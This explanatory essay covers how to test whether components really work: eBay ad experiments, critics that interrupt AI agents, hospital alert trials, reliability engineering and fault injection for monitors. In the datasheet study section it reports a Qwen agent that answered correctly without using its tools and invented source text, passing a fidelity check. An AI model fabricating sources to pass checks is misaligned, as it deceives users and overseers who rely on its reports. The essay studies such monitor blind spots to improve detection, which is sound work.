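eBay used to pay search engines to show its ads, and many people who clicked on them went on to buy something. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested whether those people would have bought anyway.

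The researchers started with searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012, eBay stopped these ads on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines but kept them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's engine to eBay fell by 5.6%. Most of this drop was seasonal, and when the researchers used Google traffic as a control, the loss was only 0.5%. The other 99.5% still arrived because people clicked on eBay's free links instead.

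eBay also advertised on more than 100 million other search phrases, such as "used gibson les paul". For these, an ad might reach someone who hadn't thought of eBay. The researchers stopped the ads in 68 of 210 US regions for 60 days. The industry usually credits an ad with any sale that soon follows a click on it. By that metric, sales fell by more than 72% in the regions without ads, which is unsurprising, since there were few ads left to click. Total sales hardly changed. The ads added an estimated 0.66%, with a 95% interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%.

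Public estimates put eBay's US revenue at $2.88 billion and its spending on these ads at $51 million. A 0.66% increase in revenue is worth about $19 million, so eBay lost 63% of what it spent. Even at the top of the interval, the increase is worth slightly less than the ads cost. A regression of revenue on ad spending, adjusted for region and date, had implied a return of more than 1,600%. People who already want to buy something search and click more, so spending and sales rise together even when the ads have no effect.

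The average hides an effect on some customers. The ads significantly increased both the number of new users and purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. They had no significant effect on more frequent buyers, whose clicks accounted for most of the cost. A lesser-known shop might therefore benefit much more from the same ads. The calculation also excludes new customers' later purchases.

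### Critics that interrupt AI agents

An AI agent can go wrong long before it finishes a task, so some developers add a *critic*, a second model that watches the agent and intervenes when it predicts failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted failure very well on tasks it hadn't seen, with an AUC of 0.94. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without adjusting the critic's probabilities, for a total of four versions.

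| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic (range over four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (research and tool use) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
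| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never helped on the first two benchmarks. Its best version had no effect on GLM-4.7's HotPotQA score, but it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's scores by about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA.

These interventions clearly had a causal effect, but the critic's predictions contributed little to it. In one experiment with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, interrupting the agent at random moments, as often as the critic did, lowered success from 57% to 49%. When the critic chose the moments, success was 51%. With 100 questions, that two-point improvement over random timing could easily be chance.

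#### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues propose a small test before deployment. The developer runs about 50 tasks with and without interventions and estimates three rates:

- p, the share of tasks that the agent fails without interventions
- r, the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes
- d, the share of the agent's successes that interventions turn into failures

The change in the success rate is then

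p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d). An agent that usually succeeds has few failures to recover and many successes to lose.

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. Because p was above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, the pilot predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points (p-value 0.014). The researchers treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

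A pilot this small can catch a severe failure like the one with MiniMax-M2.1, but it can't settle close cases. In one pass through 50 tasks, the agent would fail about 45, so a recovery rate of 12% means five or six recoveries. With only three recoveries, the threshold would rise to about 89% and the predicted gain would disappear. Developers should also measure the repeat floor, because random flips inflate both r and d.

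Better predictions wouldn't help much either. The researchers calculated that a perfect critic, one that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would add 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points.

#### What the critic may be predicting

A predictor can also have a high AUC because it recognises hard tasks, even if it can't tell when a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses no information from the run and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, it gives every attempt the same score,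 so its AUC is 0.50, no better than chance.

On larger sets of repeated attempts, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall. The real monitors tested scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task early in a run. Stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Vasudev and colleagues' figure of 0.94 also pools different tasks, so their critic may have the same weakness. Such a predictor can still help decide which tasks should get more computation, but it is a poor guide to when to stop a run.

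### Alerts in hospitals

Some of the best evidence that predictions can improve outcomes comes from hospitals, along with a lot of weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems that advised clinicians. Most of the systems improved some measure of care, such as the time to antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one was a randomised trial. The table shows those four and a fifth that found no difference in deaths.

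| System | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score, reviewed by remote nurses | Hospitals with the system and hospitals still waiting for it | 16% lower risk, after adjustment |
| Sepsis alert in five hospitals | Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, and other patients with an alert | 3.3 points lower, after adjustment |
| Sepsis alert in two emergency departments | Before and after introduction | 1.9 points lower, after adjustment |
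| Warning of high risk of death, from a heart tracing | Randomised patients | 3.6% with the system, 4.3% without |
| Warning of a weak heart, from a heart tracing | Patients assigned by record number | 4.3% with the system, 4.5% without |

The second row has the weakest comparison. Clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the illness is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has a similar problem. It reports cardiac arrests in 1.06% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert, and in 2.07% of the rest. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond might count among the rest, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

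The randomised result in the fourth row is more convincing. The trial covered 15,965 patients, and the reduction in deaths was mainly among those whose tracing the model had classified as high risk. We would expect this pattern if the warnings were responsible.

Another trial, which isn't in that review, found a larger relative reduction. NEJM Journal Watch reports that investigators randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use a warning system called CONCERN or to continue as usual. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. CONCERN predicts from nurses' records. Its developers, quoted in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, believe it works by making nurses' instincts visible to the whole team.

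In other randomised trials, accurate alerts did not detectably reduce deaths. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a 2013 trial of 19,116 patients by Bailey and colleagues. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager did not change the rate of either. In the trial in the last row of the table, the warnings led to more diagnoses of weak hearts (1.5% of patients instead of 1.1%) and more visits from cardiologists, but no detectable change in deaths within 30 days. The interval for the risk of death runs from 16% lower to 17% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible.

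Measuring what staff do can help explain a result. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a staggered, non-randomised introduction in Korean hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, 6.66% died with the system and 9.82% without it. But after alerts, staff did not start intensive treatment or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner. If the alerts saved lives by speeding up treatment, we would expect earlier treatment as well as fewer deaths, so something else may explain part of the difference in deaths.

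### Four ways to test a prediction in use

An evaluator can choose among four main designs, listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. *Random holdback.* The model scores every case, but the software hides the score in a random sample of them. The evaluator then compares all flagged cases in the two groups, whether or not anyone acted on the flag. Averaging over all cases would dilute the effect. Staff who see alerts for some patients may also become more watchful with others, which hides part of the benefit. Randomising whole hospital units, as in the CONCERN trial, reduces this problem.

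2. *Switching off by region.* This suits advertising and other cases where it is hard to control what each person sees. The evaluator should choose the regions at random where possible, and check that they followed the same trend as the others beforehand. With few regions, the result will be noisy. When eBay turned off ads on its own name in half of Germany's 16 states, Blake and colleagues found no measurable effect on sales, but they could have missed a small one.

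3. *Threshold comparison.* The regression discontinuity design doesn't require withholding anything, and an evaluator can often apply it to old records. It needs a lot of data, since fewer than 1% of the Wisconsin students were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to count. It also fails if staff can push a case over the cut-off, or if some other rule uses the same one.

4. *Before and after.* The University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* takes its title from a comparison of this kind. But as Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, point out, other events at the same time can strongly distort the result. A hospital that buys a warning system may also hire staff or retrain them. Adding a comparison group that didn't change helps a great deal, as it did when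 eBay's apparent loss of clicks shrank from 5.6% to 0.5%.

### When withholding is unethical

Withholding a component from people just to measure its effect is wrong when there is already good evidence that it protects them from serious harm. Withholding it is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, particularly since alerts can do harm by causing unnecessary treatment or distracting staff. A trial in a hospital or school still needs ethical review and a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

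If withholding isn't acceptable, the evaluator has several other options:

- *Introduce the component in a random order.* In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually gets the component, and chance decides when. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan to test a cardiac arrest warning this way.
- *Compare it with the existing tool.* Taj and colleagues describe a trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning sepsis alert with a conventional rule-based one, so no patient went without an alert. The new alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.
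- *Randomise only borderline cases.* Everyone at clearly high risk gets help, and chance decides for people near the cut-off, where the need is less certain.
- *Randomise extra support.* All schools can see the scores, for example, but a random half also get a counsellor to follow them up. This doesn't measure the effect of the scores themselves, but it does show whether a lack of follow-up is what limits them.

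## Hidden failures in other engineered systems

Engineers in other fields have long dealt with parts that can stop working without anyone noticing. Some of their methods also work for learned components, but the mathematics behind their test schedules mostly does not.

### Hidden functions

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report that United Airlines prepared for the US Department of Defense, calls a function *hidden* if the equipment's operators can't tell in normal use that it has failed. Some hidden functions run all the time but give no sign when they stop. Others, such as that of a backup pump, are needed only in an emergency. The remedy is a *failure-finding task*, a scheduled test for failures that have already happened.

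Airlines had previously relied on overhauls, believing that more frequent ones gave better protection. WBDG, a building-design guide, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that limits based only on age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the probability of failure did not rise steadily over time in most of the cases they identified. If old parts are no more likely to fail than new ones, replacing them on a schedule doesn't prevent hidden failures, and someone has to inspect the parts to find them.

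Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* estimates that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden, and that up to 80% of those need failure-finding tests. It recommends recreating the real demand where possible. For example, to test a switch that should stop a machine when its oil pressure drops, the tester should lower the oil pressure and see whether the machine stops.

### How often to test

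Suppose a safety device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, nobody notices a failure until the next test, and tests take place every T hours. At time t after a test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so its average is

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

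Lundteigen and Rausand derive this formula in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, and the international safety standard IEC 61508 contains similar formulas. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (T = 8,760 hours), the average is about 0.0044. If an emergency occurred at a random moment, the device would therefore be broken about once in 230 times. Testing twice a year would halve this risk.

The average is equivalent to about 38 hours of downtime per year, but in more than 99% of years the device doesn't fail at all. When it does fail, it stays broken until the next test, about six months later on average. A device like this would typically pass more than 100 annual tests before failing one, so a long run of passes is no reason to stop testing.

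A second device helps a lot if the two fail independently. The formula becomes (λT)²/3, which gives 0.000026, about 170 times better than one device. But if 10% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the combined figure is about 0.00046. This is only ten times better than one device, and shared causes account for about 95% of the figure. Shared causes also limit the value of keeping a redundant component as a standby.

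### What partial tests miss

The formula assumes that each test finds every failure and that repairs leave the device as good as new. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists reasons real tests fall short. Testing some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, would destroy them. Other tests are impossible while the plant is running, or would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials. A test can also miss a failed part because a redundant one performs its function.

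Even a small gap in a test can matter. Suppose the annual test finds 90% of failures and the other 10% remain until an overhaul every ten years. The average probability of failure on demand is then

0.9 × λ × 8,760/2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600/2 = 0.0039 + 0.0044 = 0.0083

This is nearly twice the original figure, and more than half of it comes from failures that the annual test can't find. Running that test every day wouldn't reduce their contribution. Some engineers therefore add a separate term for these failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*.

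Writing a record to an agent's memory and reading it back is a partial test in this sense. Running it more often catches a broken database sooner, but does not show whether retrieved records affect the model's output.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, then failed to close. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the plant lost cooling water for more than two hours.

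The light correctly showed the command, but the operators needed to know the valve's position or, better still, whether water was still escaping. The operators also contributed to the accident by overlooking other signs of the leak and cutting the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the supply.

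The plant's emergency feedwater system also had a similar hidden failure. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators. The operators took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed. Anyone monitoring only the pumps would have thought the system was working.

The plant's charcoal filters for catching radioactive iodine also did not perform as designed, apparently because earlier misuse had depleted some of the charcoal. Filtering iodine is a typical hidden function, since nobody notices a spent filter until there is iodine to catch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had waived a required test of the filters in one building and had never required one in another.

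### GitLab's backups

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a secondary copy of its main database and deleted data from the primary by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when the staff looked for a copy to restore:

- *Daily database backups.* The storage location was empty. The backup program was for version 9.2 of the database software, while the database ran version 9.6, so every attempt ended in an error.
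- *Disk snapshots from the cloud provider.* GitLab had not turned these on for its database servers, because staff assumed the other methods were enough.
- *The secondary database.* The engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.
- *Snapshots for the test environment.* These worked, although they were not meant for disaster recovery. The last automatic one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have made one by hand about six hours before the deletion.

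GitLab used the six-hour-old snapshot. It lost data affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, and copying the database back took around 18 hours because the test environment used slow disks.

The alarm for the daily backup also had a hidden failure. The system sent an email whenever a backup failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. Staff therefore saw no error messages, just as if every backup had succeeded. A message confirming each successful backup would have been safer, because its absence would have been a warning.

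Having several backup methods may have made matters worse, since GitLab left disk snapshots off partly because it trusted the other backups. Regularly restoring a backup would have exposed the problem, but GitLab found that nobody was responsible for this. Its planned fixes included automatic database restore tests and a named owner for data safety.

### Code that tests run but don't check

The closest parallel to ablation comes from software testing. Developers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Coverage is a utilisation metric, so code can count as covered even if no test depends on what it does.

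*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a calculator that starts at zero. A test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. The test runs every line of the calculator, so coverage is 100%. But if a developer deletes the code that does the adding, the result stays at zero, which is also even, and the test still passes.

They call the adding code *pseudo-tested*. In Java, the language they studied, programs consist largely of named blocks of code called methods, and the procedure for finding pseudo-tested methods is as follows:

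1. Run all the tests once and record which methods each test runs.
2. Empty one method. If it has to return a value, return a constant instead, and make a separate version for each of two constants, such as true and false, or 0 and 1.
3. Rerun the tests that cover the method.
4. If no test fails on any version, the method is pseudo-tested. Restore it and move on to the next.

The procedure skips methods that are already empty or too simple to be worth testing. It uses two constants because one might happen to be the right answer.

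Niedermayr and colleagues applied this to 14 open-source projects. In most of them, between 6% and 53% of covered methods were pseudo-tested, and the extremes were 1.9% and 71.4%. The average was 11.4% in the six projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and 35.5% in the eight with system tests, which run much of the program and typically check only the final result. Coverage was therefore a much better guide to test effectiveness for unit tests than for system tests.

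*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis on 21 Java projects. All of them had pseudo-tested methods, at rates from 1% to 46%. Overall, 2,540 of the 28,808 methods analysed (9%) were pseudo-tested. The range is lower than in the first study partly because the 2018 study excluded outdated methods and tried more replacement values.

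#### The code or the tests?

A pseudo-tested method isn't necessarily useless. In the calculator, the adding code is essential and the test is bad. An ablation on a benchmark has the same ambiguity, because a component without an effect there may be inert, or it may be dormant because the benchmark never needs it. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found several ways in which tests missed useful code:

- *The check was too weak.* One method wrote the same data to two places, and a test checked that the two copies matched. With the method emptied, both copies were empty and still matched. An integrity check that compares two copies of a memory has the same weakness.
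- *The situation never arose.* A method in a security tool stopped the program if it received fewer than two inputs. The tests always supplied more than two, so removing this safeguard changed nothing.
- *The tests measured the wrong outcome.* In a program for solving logic problems, 68 tests ran a method that speeds up the search. They gave the same results without it because they didn't show its advantage. The developer added a harder test that did.

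They also reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 of them were worth extra testing. The developers wanted better tests for core functions and for checks that inputs are valid, but cared less about debugging messages, automatically generated code and methods too simple to go wrong. Similarly, an evaluator who finds ten components with no measurable effect doesn't need to investigate them all equally thoroughly.

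Corrupting a component is a different test from removing it. In jsoup, a program for reading web pages, the researchers made 69 small changes to one method, and the tests caught all 69 because each crashed the program. When they emptied the method, every test passed. Someone who had tried only the small changes would have thought the tests checked the method thoroughly. Replacing a component's output with noise or zeros can mislead in the same way.

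#### Tests written by language models

This problem is more pressing now that language models write so many tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models had written for complex Java functions. Nearly 20% did not run successfully. The researchers then altered individual parts of the code and checked whether the remaining tests caught the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, these tests scored only 0.10 for error-handling code.

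The tests also covered ordinary inputs much better than unusual ones. They included a true/false value in more than 93% of the cases that called for one, but included a negative number in only 23.8% of the cases that called for that. Error handling is a hidden function because it runs only when something else has gone wrong. The tests were therefore weakest where faults are also least likely to show up in ordinary use.

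### When the monitor and the user disagree

Large computer systems usually have monitors that detect failed machines and replace them. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes failures at Microsoft's Azure cloud service that these monitors missed. A system has a *gray failure* when it appears unhealthy to at least one of its users (people or other programs) but healthy to its own monitor.

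| | The user sees no problem | The user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees no problem | Healthy, or a fault too small to notice | Gray failure |
| The monitor sees a problem | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, which the system will try to repair |

Failures often stay hidden because the monitor and the user depend on different parts of the system. Many programs send a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that they are running. If the part that handles requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats isn't, the monitor will report the program as healthy while every request fails. In one type of incident at Azure, a software fault cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. The monitor still received the machine's heartbeats through the computer that hosted it, so Azure took no action until the customer complained.

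Gray failures can also reverse the usual benefit of spare parts. In a data centre with n central switches, suppose that answering a request involves m messages, each through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that a request uses a particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If a request sends 20 messages, each through one of 4 switches chosen at random, the chance that at least one message passes through a given switch is 99.7%. If a switch fails completely, the network routes messages around it. But a switch that only drops some messages at random stays in use, and it delays nearly every request that has to wait for all its replies. Adding more switches then makes it more likely that at least one of them is faulty.

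Automatic repairs can make a failure worse if they are based on a wrong diagnosis. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The server kept receiving data, crashing and restarting. The system eventually removed it, which increased the load on the other servers until they began to fail too.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of health instead of relying on a heartbeat, and sending test requests that imitate what users do. But too many test requests can overload a struggling system. They also suggest combining observations from many parts of the system. Panorama, a later tool, does this by making existing components observe each other, according to an NC State University talk announcement.

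Users may not notice when a learned component fails silently. A customer whose machine has lost its network connection knows that something is wrong, but someone using an assistant with a useless memory gets the same answers as without the memory, and may never have seen better ones. The user can be satisfied while the monitoring also looks healthy. Evaluators therefore have to compare outcomes with and without the component's real output, in addition to measuring at the point of use.

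### Testing the detector

A monitor that has never raised an alarm may be watching a healthy system, or it may be broken, as GitLab's failure emails were. Testers can distinguish the two cases with *fault injection*, a positive control in which they deliberately break something and check whether the monitor reports it.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, August 2026) studies AI agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic parts. The usual metric, fidelity, is whether the agent's answer matches the datasheet. During development, a Qwen model passed this check on every question without opening a datasheet. A setting meant to keep its answers in the right format had accidentally prevented it from using its tools, so it answered without them and invented the source text. Someone discovered this by reading the log of tool calls.

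Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that flag a correct answer as suspicious. The first applies if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet. The second applies if it navigated the datasheet but never used the text-search or table-extraction tools, which would allow a second look. To test the rules, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 questions twice, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools, and set the recorded answer to a correct one. Scoring fidelity flagged none of these 50 planted failures, while the two rules flagged all 50.

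The experiment's design guaranteed both results. The researchers supplied correct answers, so fidelity had to pass, and they withheld exactly the tools that the rules check for, so the rules had to fire. The experiment confirms that the rules work as written and that fidelity can't detect this kind of failure. Ye and Lin acknowledge that it doesn't show what share of real failures the rules would catch.

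The false-alarm test was more informative. The rules flagged none of 207 normal runs with correct answers. But these runs covered only 25 questions, and repeated runs of one question tend to behave alike. If each question counts as one independent case, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11%. Every normal run used the search or table tools at least once, so the second rule would miss an agent that merely became careless.

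Another experiment tested failures that the rules were not designed to catch. The agents could use all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. In 100 runs with two models, the agents answered eight times and were wrong every time. Six of those answers were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. The rules can't catch this, because the agent did call its tools. Scoring fidelity would catch it, but only on a benchmark with known answers.

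Planted faults are often easier to catch than real ones, as they were for Gwardys's checks of training code. It helps if someone who hasn't seen the monitor's rules chooses the faults, and if some of them are mild. For an agent's memory, the tester could delete the records, swap them with another user's, return outdated ones, or cut them from the prompt after retrieval. A monitor that counts retrieval hits would probably catch only the deleted records.

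### What carries over to learned components

Most hidden functions matter only when a particular need arises, so the test has to create that need. To test a memory, the evaluator asks a question that the system can answer only from a stored record. To test a critic, the evaluator gives an agent a task that it is about to fail in a known way. If the component handles several kinds of demand, the evaluator should test each of them, since a test that covers 90% of the possible failures can leave more than half of the risk.

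*A component's effect is best measured at the point of use.* The valve light showed only that a command had been sent, and the heartbeat showed only that a program was running. The equivalent mistakes with a learned component are logging what a memory returned without checking what the model received, or counting the alerts a hospital system sent without checking what staff did.

Engineers should retest a learned component after every retraining and whenever the surrounding software or the inputs change. They test physical devices at regular intervals because those can fail at any moment, but a trained model's weights don't wear out, and its behaviour changes mainly when someone changes the weights, the software or the inputs. A retest is needed even if the retraining left the component itself untouched, because the part that reads its output may have learned to ignore it.

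Suppose a team changes its system every week, and each change has a 2% chance of silently disabling the memory. If the team retests every 13 weeks and repairs any fault it finds, the memory will be broken about 13% of the time. This estimate resembles the λT/2 calculation, but counts changes instead of hours. If the team instead runs a reliable test on each change before release, the memory will almost never be broken in use.

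The 2% is invented, however, and a team is unlikely to know the real figure, whereas manufacturers can estimate λ by watching many similar devices fail. The formula also requires failures to arrive at random and at a constant rate, and changes to a learned system vary too much in their effects to meet that requirement. One new prompt template may be certain to break a memory, while a hundred routine updates may not affect it.

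Copies of a model don't fail independently either. If 25 servers run the same weights with the same software, a training fault affects all 25, so extra copies give no protection against it. But a test of one copy covers all the others with the same configuration, which isn't true of 25 valves.

An evaluator can still estimate the chance of failure per demand by testing many demands directly. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.0044 takes about 680 independent demands without a single failure, and these have to resemble the demands that arise in real use. A small effect on average outcomes can take even more cases to measure, so a full test after every minor change is often too expensive. A reasonable schedule combines quick checks with full tests:

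| Event | What may have changed | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or replacement of the component, or of the part that reads its output | Whether the system uses the output, and how | Full paired comparison of outcomes, including cases that need the component |
| New prompt format, software version or search setting | Whether the output reaches the reader | Insert a record that should change the answer, and run the full test if it doesn't |
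| New users, tasks or data source | How often the component matters, and in which direction | Paired comparison on cases from the new setting |
| No known change | Gradual shifts in the inputs, or changes by an outside supplier | Quick check at regular intervals, plus a planted fault to test the monitor |

The last row is necessary because teams don't always hear about changes. Partway through the datasheet study, an update to the servers running Qwen stopped it from making proper tool calls when the required answer format was complex. The servers still reported every request as successful.

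Frequent retesting produces some false alarms by chance, so the team should repeat a failed test before rebuilding the component. Someone also has to be responsible for running the tests on schedule, or they may never be run, as happened with GitLab's backups.
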